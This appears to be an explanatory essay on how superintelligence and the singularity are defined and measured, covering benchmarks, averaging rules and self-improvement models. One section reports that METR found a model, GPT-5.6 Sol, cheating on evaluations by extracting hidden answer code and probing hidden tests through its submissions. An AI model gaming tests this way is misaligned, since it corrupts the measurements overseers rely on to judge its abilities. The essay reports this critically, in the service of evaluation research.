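Good's definition refers to intellectual activities and Bostrom's to cognitive performance, so a machine could satisfy either without being able to lay bricks. GovAI's definition covers "almost all" tasks that are economically relevant today, many of which, such as nursing and plumbing, require manual work. Yann LeCun's objection concerns driving, which is both physical and mental. Engineers solved the mechanical part long ago, and the remaining difficulty is perceiving the road and deciding what to do. It therefore seems reasonable to count driving as largely a mental task, which would make LeCun's objection relevant even to a purely intellectual definition.

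Klainerman doubts that the mental and the physical can be separated so neatly. He argues that hunger, pain, fear and movement shape human thought, and that cameras and mechanical limbs wouldn't give a machine those experiences. Chalmers answers such arguments in two ways. In the original paper, he stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, so an inner experience counts only if it affects what a system does. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he adds that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, developers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. This second answer supports the claim that human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't settle whether a machine without a body has surpassed people if it outperforms them at all desk work.

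Other abilities are hard to reduce to a list of tasks. Klainerman points out that standard IQ tests don't adequately capture people's ability to choose worthwhile goals, judge when to give up on one, or question the assumptions of a problem they are given. If "all intellectual activities" includes these, a machine could beat humans at every task on a long list and still fall short of Good's definition.

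The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects more generally that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be centred on humans and will distort what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This is a good defence of Bostrom's "domains of interest", but it also means that the threshold could move if people's interests changed.

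"Almost all" and "virtually all" are hard to apply without an agreed list of tasks, because dividing the tasks differently can change the proportion. For example, one variant of chess has 960 possible starting positions. Someone who listed each position as a separate task, along with 40 other tasks such as teaching and cooking, could say that a chess engine was better than people at 96 per cent of tasks. Counting each occupation once, or weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them, would prevent this, but the two methods could give different results.

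GovAI's definition excludes tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. Without this exclusion, a parliament could change when machines meet the definition by changing which tasks are reserved for humans, even if the machines' abilities stayed the same.

None of the four classic definitions includes cost, but in a 2022 survey, AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers. Suppose a system writes better proofs than any mathematician, but each proof costs $2 million in computing, while a mathematician would charge $200,000. The system already surpasses people at proof by Good's definition, but it doesn't meet the survey's standard. If the price of computing halved every year, the system would meet that standard after about 3.3 years without becoming any better at mathematics.

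The researchers' median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of reaching that standard by 2061. In an earlier survey using GovAI's looser definition, members of the public put the chance at 54 per cent within ten years. The different wording may explain part of this gap, but the surveys also questioned different groups of people, so it's impossible to tell from their results how large that part is.

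### A calculator, a chess engine and a theorem prover

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person. It would pass any reasonable test of which humans a machine must beat and by how much, so it fails all four definitions only because arithmetic is a single activity.

The chess engine is a harder case, because people have traditionally treated chess as a sign of intelligence. Klainerman asks whether AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is more intelligent than the engineers who made it. It isn't superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, because two board games are not virtually all domains of interest. Whether it meets Chalmers's definitions depends on how much weight we give chess in the overall measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task, even an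 IQ test, doesn't justify assuming that a system has broad abilities, which is a reason to keep that weight small.

The third case is a machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot drive. If it can do nothing except mathematics, it fails for the same reason as the calculator. If it is also far better than the best specialist at every other kind of desk work, it satisfies Bostrom's definition, provided that driving and other practical skills are few enough to be exceptions under "virtually all". It fails Good's definition if driving is an intellectual activity. It fails the 2022 survey's either way, because that definition covers every task. It also fails GovAI's, because a machine without a body can't do the building, cooking and nursing that make up much of the economy.

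*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures don't by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. This is a fair warning against calling a system stupid because of one silly mistake. But a single intellectual activity at which a person still does better is enough to refute the claim that a machine is ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

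### When an average passes the human level

Today's systems have an **uneven profile** if they far exceed humans at some tasks and fall short at others. Good noticed this pattern early, writing that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation but people were more imaginative.

Minds with uneven abilities are hard to rank on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Kurzweil and Bostrom for seeming to assume that intelligence has only one dimension. A comment on the LessWrong post *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on AI ethics and superintelligence* compares intelligence with physical fitness. One person may be a better sprinter and another a better high jumper, but people who are good at one athletic skill tend to be good at others, so it still makes sense to call someone fit.

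The comparison works for people because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers cautions that correlations found among humans need not hold in artificial systems. For example, a person who could multiply twelve-digit numbers instantly would probably be good at other mathematics, but a calculator has no other abilities.

An invented example shows what follows when the correlation is weak. Suppose observers score a machine and a human on five tasks, and divide the machine's score by the human's. A ratio above 1 means that the machine is ahead. The ratios today are 8, 4, 2, 0.9 and 0.3, and each doubles every year. Observers could summarise them in several ways:

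- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the ratios divided by five: 15.2 ÷ 5 = 3.04.
- The median is the middle ratio, 2.
- The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the ratios. The product is 17.28, and its fifth root is about 1.77.

Every ratio doubles each year, so each of these summaries does too. If a summary is now *v*, then log₂ *v* years ago it was 1. If *v* is below 1, the logarithm is negative, and the summary will reach 1 in −log₂ *v* years.

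| Rule for "better than humans" | Value today | When it passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio | 8 | 3 years ago |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.04 | 1.6 years ago |
| Median | 2 | 1 year ago |
| Geometric mean | 1.77 | 0.8 years ago |
| Lowest ratio | 0.3 | In 1.7 years |

Two observers who agree on every score could therefore disagree by more than three years about when the machine overtook people if one uses the arithmetic mean and the other the lowest ratio. The choice of rule matters only because the five ratios differ. If all five were 2, every rule would give the same date, one year ago.

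The arithmetic mean is the least suitable of these averages, because one enormous ratio can outweigh any number of failures. A calculator that was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and scored zero on the other four tasks would have a mean of 200,000, but a median and geometric mean of zero. With the arithmetic mean, who comes out ahead can also depend on which score is divided by which. Dividing the human scores by the machine's, instead of the other way round, gives 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.33. Their mean is 1.06, which puts people slightly ahead, where they would stay for about another month. The geometric mean avoids this problem, because inverting the ratios changes it from 1.77 to 0.57, and both figures put the machine ahead.

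Both means also depend on the units. If a person answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and a machine answers 99 per cent, the ratio of the machine's score to the person's is 1.1, and no machine could raise it above about 1.11. Measured by errors, the machine is ten times better, because the person makes ten errors for every one the machine makes. Switching between these scales changes the means without changing who is ahead. With five tasks, the median ratio passes 1 when the machine outperforms the person at a third task, and the lowest ratio passes 1 when the machine does so at the fifth, so both dates depend on which tasks are listed but not on the scale.

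The dates also depend on which human the machine is compared with and how large a lead is required. If the human in the example is a typical person, and the best expert scores four times as high on every task, using the expert instead delays each crossing by two years. Requiring a tenfold lead, which is one reading of "far surpass", adds another 3.3 years. The machine passed the typical person at its best task three years ago, but it would take about seven more years to outdo the best expert tenfold at every task.

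The example assumes that every ability doubles at the same rate, but real progress is likely to be less even. If the weakest ability doubled only every four years, the machine would need almost seven years, instead of 1.7, to match a typical person at all five tasks. If that ability didn't improve at all, the machine would never match a typical person at all five, but its arithmetic mean would keep rising.

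### Must the machine win at everything?

Some people would say that only the lowest ratio, not any of the averages, captures the idea of surpassing humanity. Good's definition supports this view because it covers all intellectual activities, so brilliance at one can't make up for weakness at another.

The usual reply is that no individual human meets this standard either. Einstein could not have beaten the chess champions of his day, but we don't consider him less intelligent for that. Most people would fail even if they only had to beat the median person at each task. Half of all people are above the median at any one task, so if abilities were independent, only one person in 32 would be above it at each of five tasks, and about one in a million at each of twenty. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true shares would be higher, but people above the median at every task would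 still be rare.

This reply is convincing when the question is whether a machine is as intelligent as a person. It would be unfair to say a machine falls short of human level just because it fails at something many people can't do either. But the reply is much weaker against Good's definition, which compares the machine with the best person at each activity. Nobody has claimed that Einstein surpassed everyone else at every intellectual activity, so his failure to do so is no reason to relax the test for a machine that people claim can.

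The every-task rule has a different weakness, because one unimportant task can disqualify a machine. If people remained better only at recognising their relatives' handwriting, the machine would not be ultraintelligent, however much it had done for medicine or physics. Bostrom's wording deals with this by allowing exceptions and ignoring domains of no interest. But unless observers agree on the exceptions before they test the machine, its supporters can dismiss any task it fails as uninteresting, and its critics can keep adding tasks until it fails one.

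## Measuring whether the human level has been passed

Several groups have tried to turn "as good as a human" into a test with a pass mark. Most of these tests are designed for AGI, so a machine could pass and still fall well short of I. J. Good's or Nick Bostrom's definition. The tests are still relevant to those definitions, because a machine that lacks many ordinary human abilities is unlikely to have surpassed people in all areas.

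### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. These categories are based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of mental testing. The paper's 33 authors include the sceptic Gary Marcus.

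| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

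Many of the tasks are easy for people. For example, a grader might test long-term memory storage by asking the model to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

Adding up the points is equivalent to taking an arithmetic mean, which hides GPT-5's score of zero on one ability. Its median score is 5 out of 10, but its geometric mean is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a machine earn nine points for processing speed even if it retains nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the arithmetic mean. These objections affect how close to passing a failing machine appears, but not which machines pass, because a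 system reaches 100 only with full marks for every ability.

Extending the rise from 27 to 57 in a straight line is an unsafe way to predict the year in which a model will reach 100. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has the constant-sized units of a thermometer. The ten points for memory storage might take longer to gain than the previous thirty. This is a bigger problem for claims about speed than for level definitions, which mainly depend on who is ahead.

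*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) endorses using a list of abilities that psychologists fixed in advance, since nobody can quietly drop the ones a machine fails. It also points out that the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory by putting long histories into the prompt, and for its unreliable recall by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds mask a weakness. But if intelligence is a matter of behaviour, as David Chalmers stipulated, a workaround should count whenever it works. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have a better objection in the practical one, that long prompts are expensive and inadequate for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

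### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when general AI will arrive, in a weaker and a stronger version. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the weaker version's four tasks, which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge of the world
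- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT. But the question requires a single system to do all four tasks, and its rules, which the designer Andy Matuschak reproduces in his notes, exclude one "cobbled together" from specialised parts. A more recent model could probably do the first three, but someone would have to test it on them and on the game.

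The Winograd challenge also has a problem with construct validity. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and asks what is too big. The designers wanted questions that a program couldn't answer from statistics about which words occur together. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that such statistics worked far better than the designers had anticipated, so a high score isn't good evidence of the understanding the test was meant to detect.

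Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is the stronger version. According to the copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, its criteria include passing a two-hour Turing test in which participants can also exchange images and audio, answering questions from many fields, and assembling a physical model. The tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", which is a higher standard than matching the typical graduate.

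In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours finds the stronger version both too strict and too lax. A machine that could do remote office jobs might fail because of the robotics, and one that passed might still be unable to do most of those jobs or produce a new scientific insight.

### A panel of experts as judge

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a definition based on work. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a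 system existed.

The definition compares machines with professionals' performance in 2025, so later improvements in people's tools won't raise the standard. Under the cost limit, the imagined system whose proofs cost ten times a mathematician's fee would fail until its price halved.

Unfortunately, a footnote to the same article describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best professional is much harder than beating one at the 90th percentile, so two panellists could give different dates because they had different standards in mind. The definition also makes the panel the judge without specifying a test, so the panel can vote before anyone has measured a machine against accountants and translators.

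| Question | Hendrycks and colleagues | Metaculus, weaker | Metaculus, stronger | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What observers measure | Ten mental abilities | Four set tasks | A long Turing test, broad knowledge, model assembly and other skills | Useful tasks in non-physical occupations |
| Comparator | A well-educated adult | A typical college-educated person | At least some people | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
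| Passing value | 100 points | All four tasks, by one system | All criteria, by one system | Better at 90 per cent of tasks, within the cost limit |
| Judge and time | Anyone who runs the tests, with no deadline | The site, until 2200 | The site, until the end of 2199 | A majority of the panel, before 2100 |
| Failure | Less than full marks for any ability | No such system by the deadline | No such system by the deadline | No majority by 2100 |

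### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's **time horizon**, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies measuring length with the finding that the time experts needed for a task was a good predictor of whether a model would succeed. Models seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than carrying out the individual steps.

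The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 per cent on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

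probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is then one hour, so requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 per cent cuts the horizon to a quarter.

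Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR's chart of these horizons has become popular evidence that machines will soon replace office workers. A model with a two-hour horizon may still fail at many tasks that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

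On the five questions, METR specifies the measurement and the comparator but no value at which machines overtake people. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The comparator is also weaker than it sounds, because the professionals are new to each task. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone already familiar with the project.

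### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored the model's cheating (METR 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

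| How METR scored cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. The figures vary so much because few of METR's tasks are long, and the long ones largely determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. With the steepness used in the example above, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed at 41 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would succeed at 94 per cent. Marking a handful of long tasks differently could therefore move the horizon by weeks.

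None of the three methods of handling cheating is satisfactory. If cheating counts as success, the horizon partly measures skill at finding flaws in a test, which is a real ability but not the one METR wants to measure. If it counts as failure, a model that could have solved the task without cheating gets no credit. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR considered none of the figures robust and concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

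### Faulty questions

Some tests give wrong results because their questions are faulty. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If every error had been a wrong answer in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58 per cent on the old FrontierMath. Some errors are less serious, so the real limit was probably higher.

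The best score on the original Tier 4 problems was about 5 per cent at their launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set. These scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 had been given credit for all of them, it would have scored at most about 47 per cent.

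METR (2026) had similar problems with its tasks. In January, it changed or removed some because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat.

Developers could improve these tests by having specialists who didn't write the questions solve them before release, and by paying people to look for ways to cheat. After correcting a test, they could also run older models on the new version, so that readers can tell how much of a rise in scores came from better models rather than the corrections.

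### Dependence on the harness

A model's score also depends on the **harness**, the software around it during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. About 500 members of the public tried the games to provide a human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores that GPT-6 Astra received on 3 September 2026. Its best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Those results used different reasoning settings, but at the maximum setting the gap was almost as wide, at 62.7 against 98.6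 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, so Sol was below the human average either way. Nevertheless, many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness, as TNW, which had made the same comparison itself, explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

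ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it treats every developer's model alike, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The other harness seems fairer for testing whether any machine can match people at these games, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. With that harness, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

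The baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed each level, and ARC Prize didn't select players for skill at puzzles. So the result is evidence that Astra outperforms ordinary players at ARC-AGI-3, but not that it would beat the best. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

A better test would fix the harness before anyone saw the results and give people and machines equivalent tools. ARC Prize now reports both scores with clear labels, so readers can at least tell an improvement in the harness from an improvement in the model.

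### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Once the best models solve almost every problem, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them or show how much further they could go. Epoch declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September, after Astra solved the last problem no AI had solved. ARC-AGI-3 was saturated nearly as quickly, although GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4 per cent with the Standard harness. ARC Prize says its next benchmarks may have to test self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

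METR was running out of sufficiently difficult tasks even earlier. Its January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated. To estimate a model's 50 per cent horizon, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set.

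In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but they weaken the comparison with people. Paying several experts to spend months on the same task is rarely practical, so researchers have to estimate how long people would take instead of measuring it.

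Tests without a maximum score would stay useful for longer. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) included a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A faster time is always conceivable, and a machine's results can be compared with those of human competitors. Unsolved mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis have a different advantage, which is that no answer key exists for a machine to find.

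### Scores that don't carry over to real work

A test can have sound questions, a fair harness and plenty of hard tasks, but still measure something different from real work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and produce results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

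OpenAI's data on its own researchers support the same conclusion. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. These success rates imply a 50 per cent horizon of less than four hours, well below METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, even with cheating counted as failure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmark-based charts badly mislead people about current capabilities, and that the gap between charts and reality is widening.

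Naam is right that the charts don't describe real work, but the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI's researchers know their projects, so a task that takes one of them three hours might take METR's contractors a whole day. A shorter horizon on OpenAI's scale could therefore represent the same ability. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate understates the progress. The 46 per cent is also an average across different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

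In a report on Anthropic, METR warned that an index of easily verified tasks might overstate how much models have really improved, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A better test would take a random sample of tasks from ordinary workplaces before anyone knew which ones a machine could do. Employees and machines would get the same background information, and experts would judge the finished work without knowing who had produced it. This would be slow and expensive, and companies might not want to share their work, which helps explain why benchmarks are still common.

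### Many flawed tests together

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that success on many independent tests is good evidence even if every test has flaws. A wrong answer key in a mathematics test is unrelated to the harness in a puzzle game, so such separate flaws are unlikely to make a weak machine look strong every time.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence that a machine has reached the human level if the tests are independent than if they share a flaw. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a machine matches people at desk work in general. The machine then passes five tests, each of which it was twice as likely to pass if it matches people as if it doesn't. If the tests are independent, the odds double five times under Bayes' rule, to 8 to 1, and the probability rises to 89 per cent. If all five share one flaw, so that a machine that passes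 one will pass the others whether or not it matches people, the odds double only once and the probability rises to 33 per cent.

Some of the flaws strengthen the defenders' case. Wrong answer keys and a test harness that deletes the model's reasoning usually lower a good model's score, so a high score despite them is more impressive. But cheating raises scores, as does training on questions that resemble the test, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions.

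A computer can check the results of FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's original tasks. Developers also find such tasks the easiest to train models on, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A model could therefore do well on all three benchmarks without being good at work where success is hard to define. Because the benchmarks cover different subjects, high scores on all three are strong evidence of ability at problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence of ability at anything else.

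Tests of judgement would add more independent evidence, and so far models have done poorly on them. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Rating arguments is an intellectual activity, so if the result holds up, the models METR tested are not ultraintelligent in Good's sense. Bostrom's "virtually all" would still allow this exception, provided there were few others.

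## Machines that improve machines: the self-improvement threshold

A self-improvement definition of the singularity has to state how strongly one improvement must help to produce the next. I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine, which could design better machines than people can, would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion. But an explosion would not necessarily follow, because even if the machine could design a better successor, each further improvement could be harder than the last.

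### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, described the singularity as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He doubted this runaway growth, but he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, so he did not object to a definition based on level of capability.

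One of Walsh's main objections is that skill at a task differs from skill at getting better at it. By 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come from people rather than from the speech recognition systems. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's six objections, and answers that a machine superior to people in every domain would also be superior at AI research. That is true of Good's machine, but it leaves open whether each successor would be enough of an improvement to speed up the next.

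Walsh also expects diminishing returns. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, a system that starts at 1 and first gains 0.5 never gets beyond 2. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... He is right about the mathematics, but the series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. At one generation per year, that would take more than 12,000 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. The outcome depends on how long each generation takes as well as how much it gains.

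The other objections are weaker. Walsh argues that Vinge's sped-up dog still wouldn't play chess, and Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment. Walsh also mentions physical limits and problems that no computer can solve. Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be far away and that a superintelligence needn't solve those problems. He seems right about both, since an intelligence explosion could still happen even if it eventually stopped at a limit far above human ability.

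Walsh is more convincing when he denies that human intelligence is a natural tipping point. He asks whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest one before runaway growth began. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a general-purpose computer can. But the thesis concerns only what can be computed, and gives no reason to think rapid improvement starts at human level. It could start below that level, in a machine that is good at AI research and little else, or well above it.

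David Chalmers states the assumption that Good left out of the argument. As Yampolskiy explains, Chalmers assumes that as intelligence increases, the ability to design the next system increases proportionately. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 25th will be more than ten times as intelligent as the first designer. Those 25 generations could take 25 months or 25 decades.

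### Automating research and accelerating it

Writers often call all of this "recursive self-improvement", but mean different things by it. In a July 2026 note published by METR, two of its researchers report that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no people. The first sense is too broad to mark a singularity, since blacksmiths have long used hammers to make better hammers.

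*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term and defines several narrower ones. The table also includes the weaker claim that AI makes research faster.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI makes research faster | Progress is quicker with AI than without it |
| AI can automate research | AI makes improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost |
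| Self-sustaining acceleration | The growth rate rises as capability rises, even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed |
| Intelligence explosion | Capability reaches infinity in finite time |

A company could replace every researcher with an AI that works at the same cost and pace, which would automate research without making it faster. Engineers who use AI to write code twice as fast speed up research, but people remain essential. Neither change guarantees that progress will keep accelerating. If the difficulty of finding good ideas rises quickly enough, even a fully automated laboratory will slow down.

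The history in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mainly describes automation. Anthropic's employees wrote the code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files. Anthropic reserves "full recursive self-improvement" for a later stage, in which systems can build their own successors. A company could reach that stage without self-sustaining acceleration, so each requires separate evidence.

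### The feedback exponent

A simple equation distinguishes progress that sustains its own acceleration from progress that doesn't:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*p*

Here *I* is capability, *t* is time and *c* depends on how many people and computers work on the problem. The **feedback exponent**, *p*, is the power to which capability is raised in the equation for its growth rate. If *p* is 0, capability doesn't help research and grows by the same amount every year. If *p* is 1, it grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *p* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and capability in the equation reaches infinity in finite time. When capability starts at 1, this takes 1 ÷ (*c*(*p* − 1)) years.

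Suppose capability starts at 1 and *c* is 0.5 a year. With an exponent of 1.2, capability becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 years, although its growth looks unremarkable at first.

| Exponent | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 8 years | Long-term behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.49 | 7.6 | 19 | Keeps growing, by a falling percentage |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 12.2 | 55 | Keeps growing, by a constant percentage |
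| 1.2 | 3.05 | 32 | 3,125 | Infinite at year 10 |

After two years, the middle and bottom rows differ by only 12 per cent, which noisy benchmarks might not reveal. In practice, observers don't know *c* either, so they could explain any of the three figures with any of the three exponents by choosing a suitable *c*. They would have to examine the shape of the curve to tell the exponents apart.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines two kinds of singularity. In a "weak" singularity, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In a "strong" one, it approaches infinity in finite time. The first is a level definition, and the second is a demanding self-improvement definition. A strong singularity implies a weak one, because machine intelligence that grows to infinity must pass the human level. The reverse isn't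 true, since machines could overtake people with an exponent of 1, or even 0.

In Kendiukhov's basic model, human engineers start out 100 times as intelligent as machines. Machine intelligence, which he represents by processor speed, doubles every 18 months and catches up in about ten years. Machines then replace the engineers, the exponent becomes 2, and intelligence reaches infinity a little over two years later. Kendiukhov offers these figures only as an illustration, and processor speed is a poor measure of intelligence. He also notes that the faster growth might begin earlier if machines become good at AI research before they match people in general.

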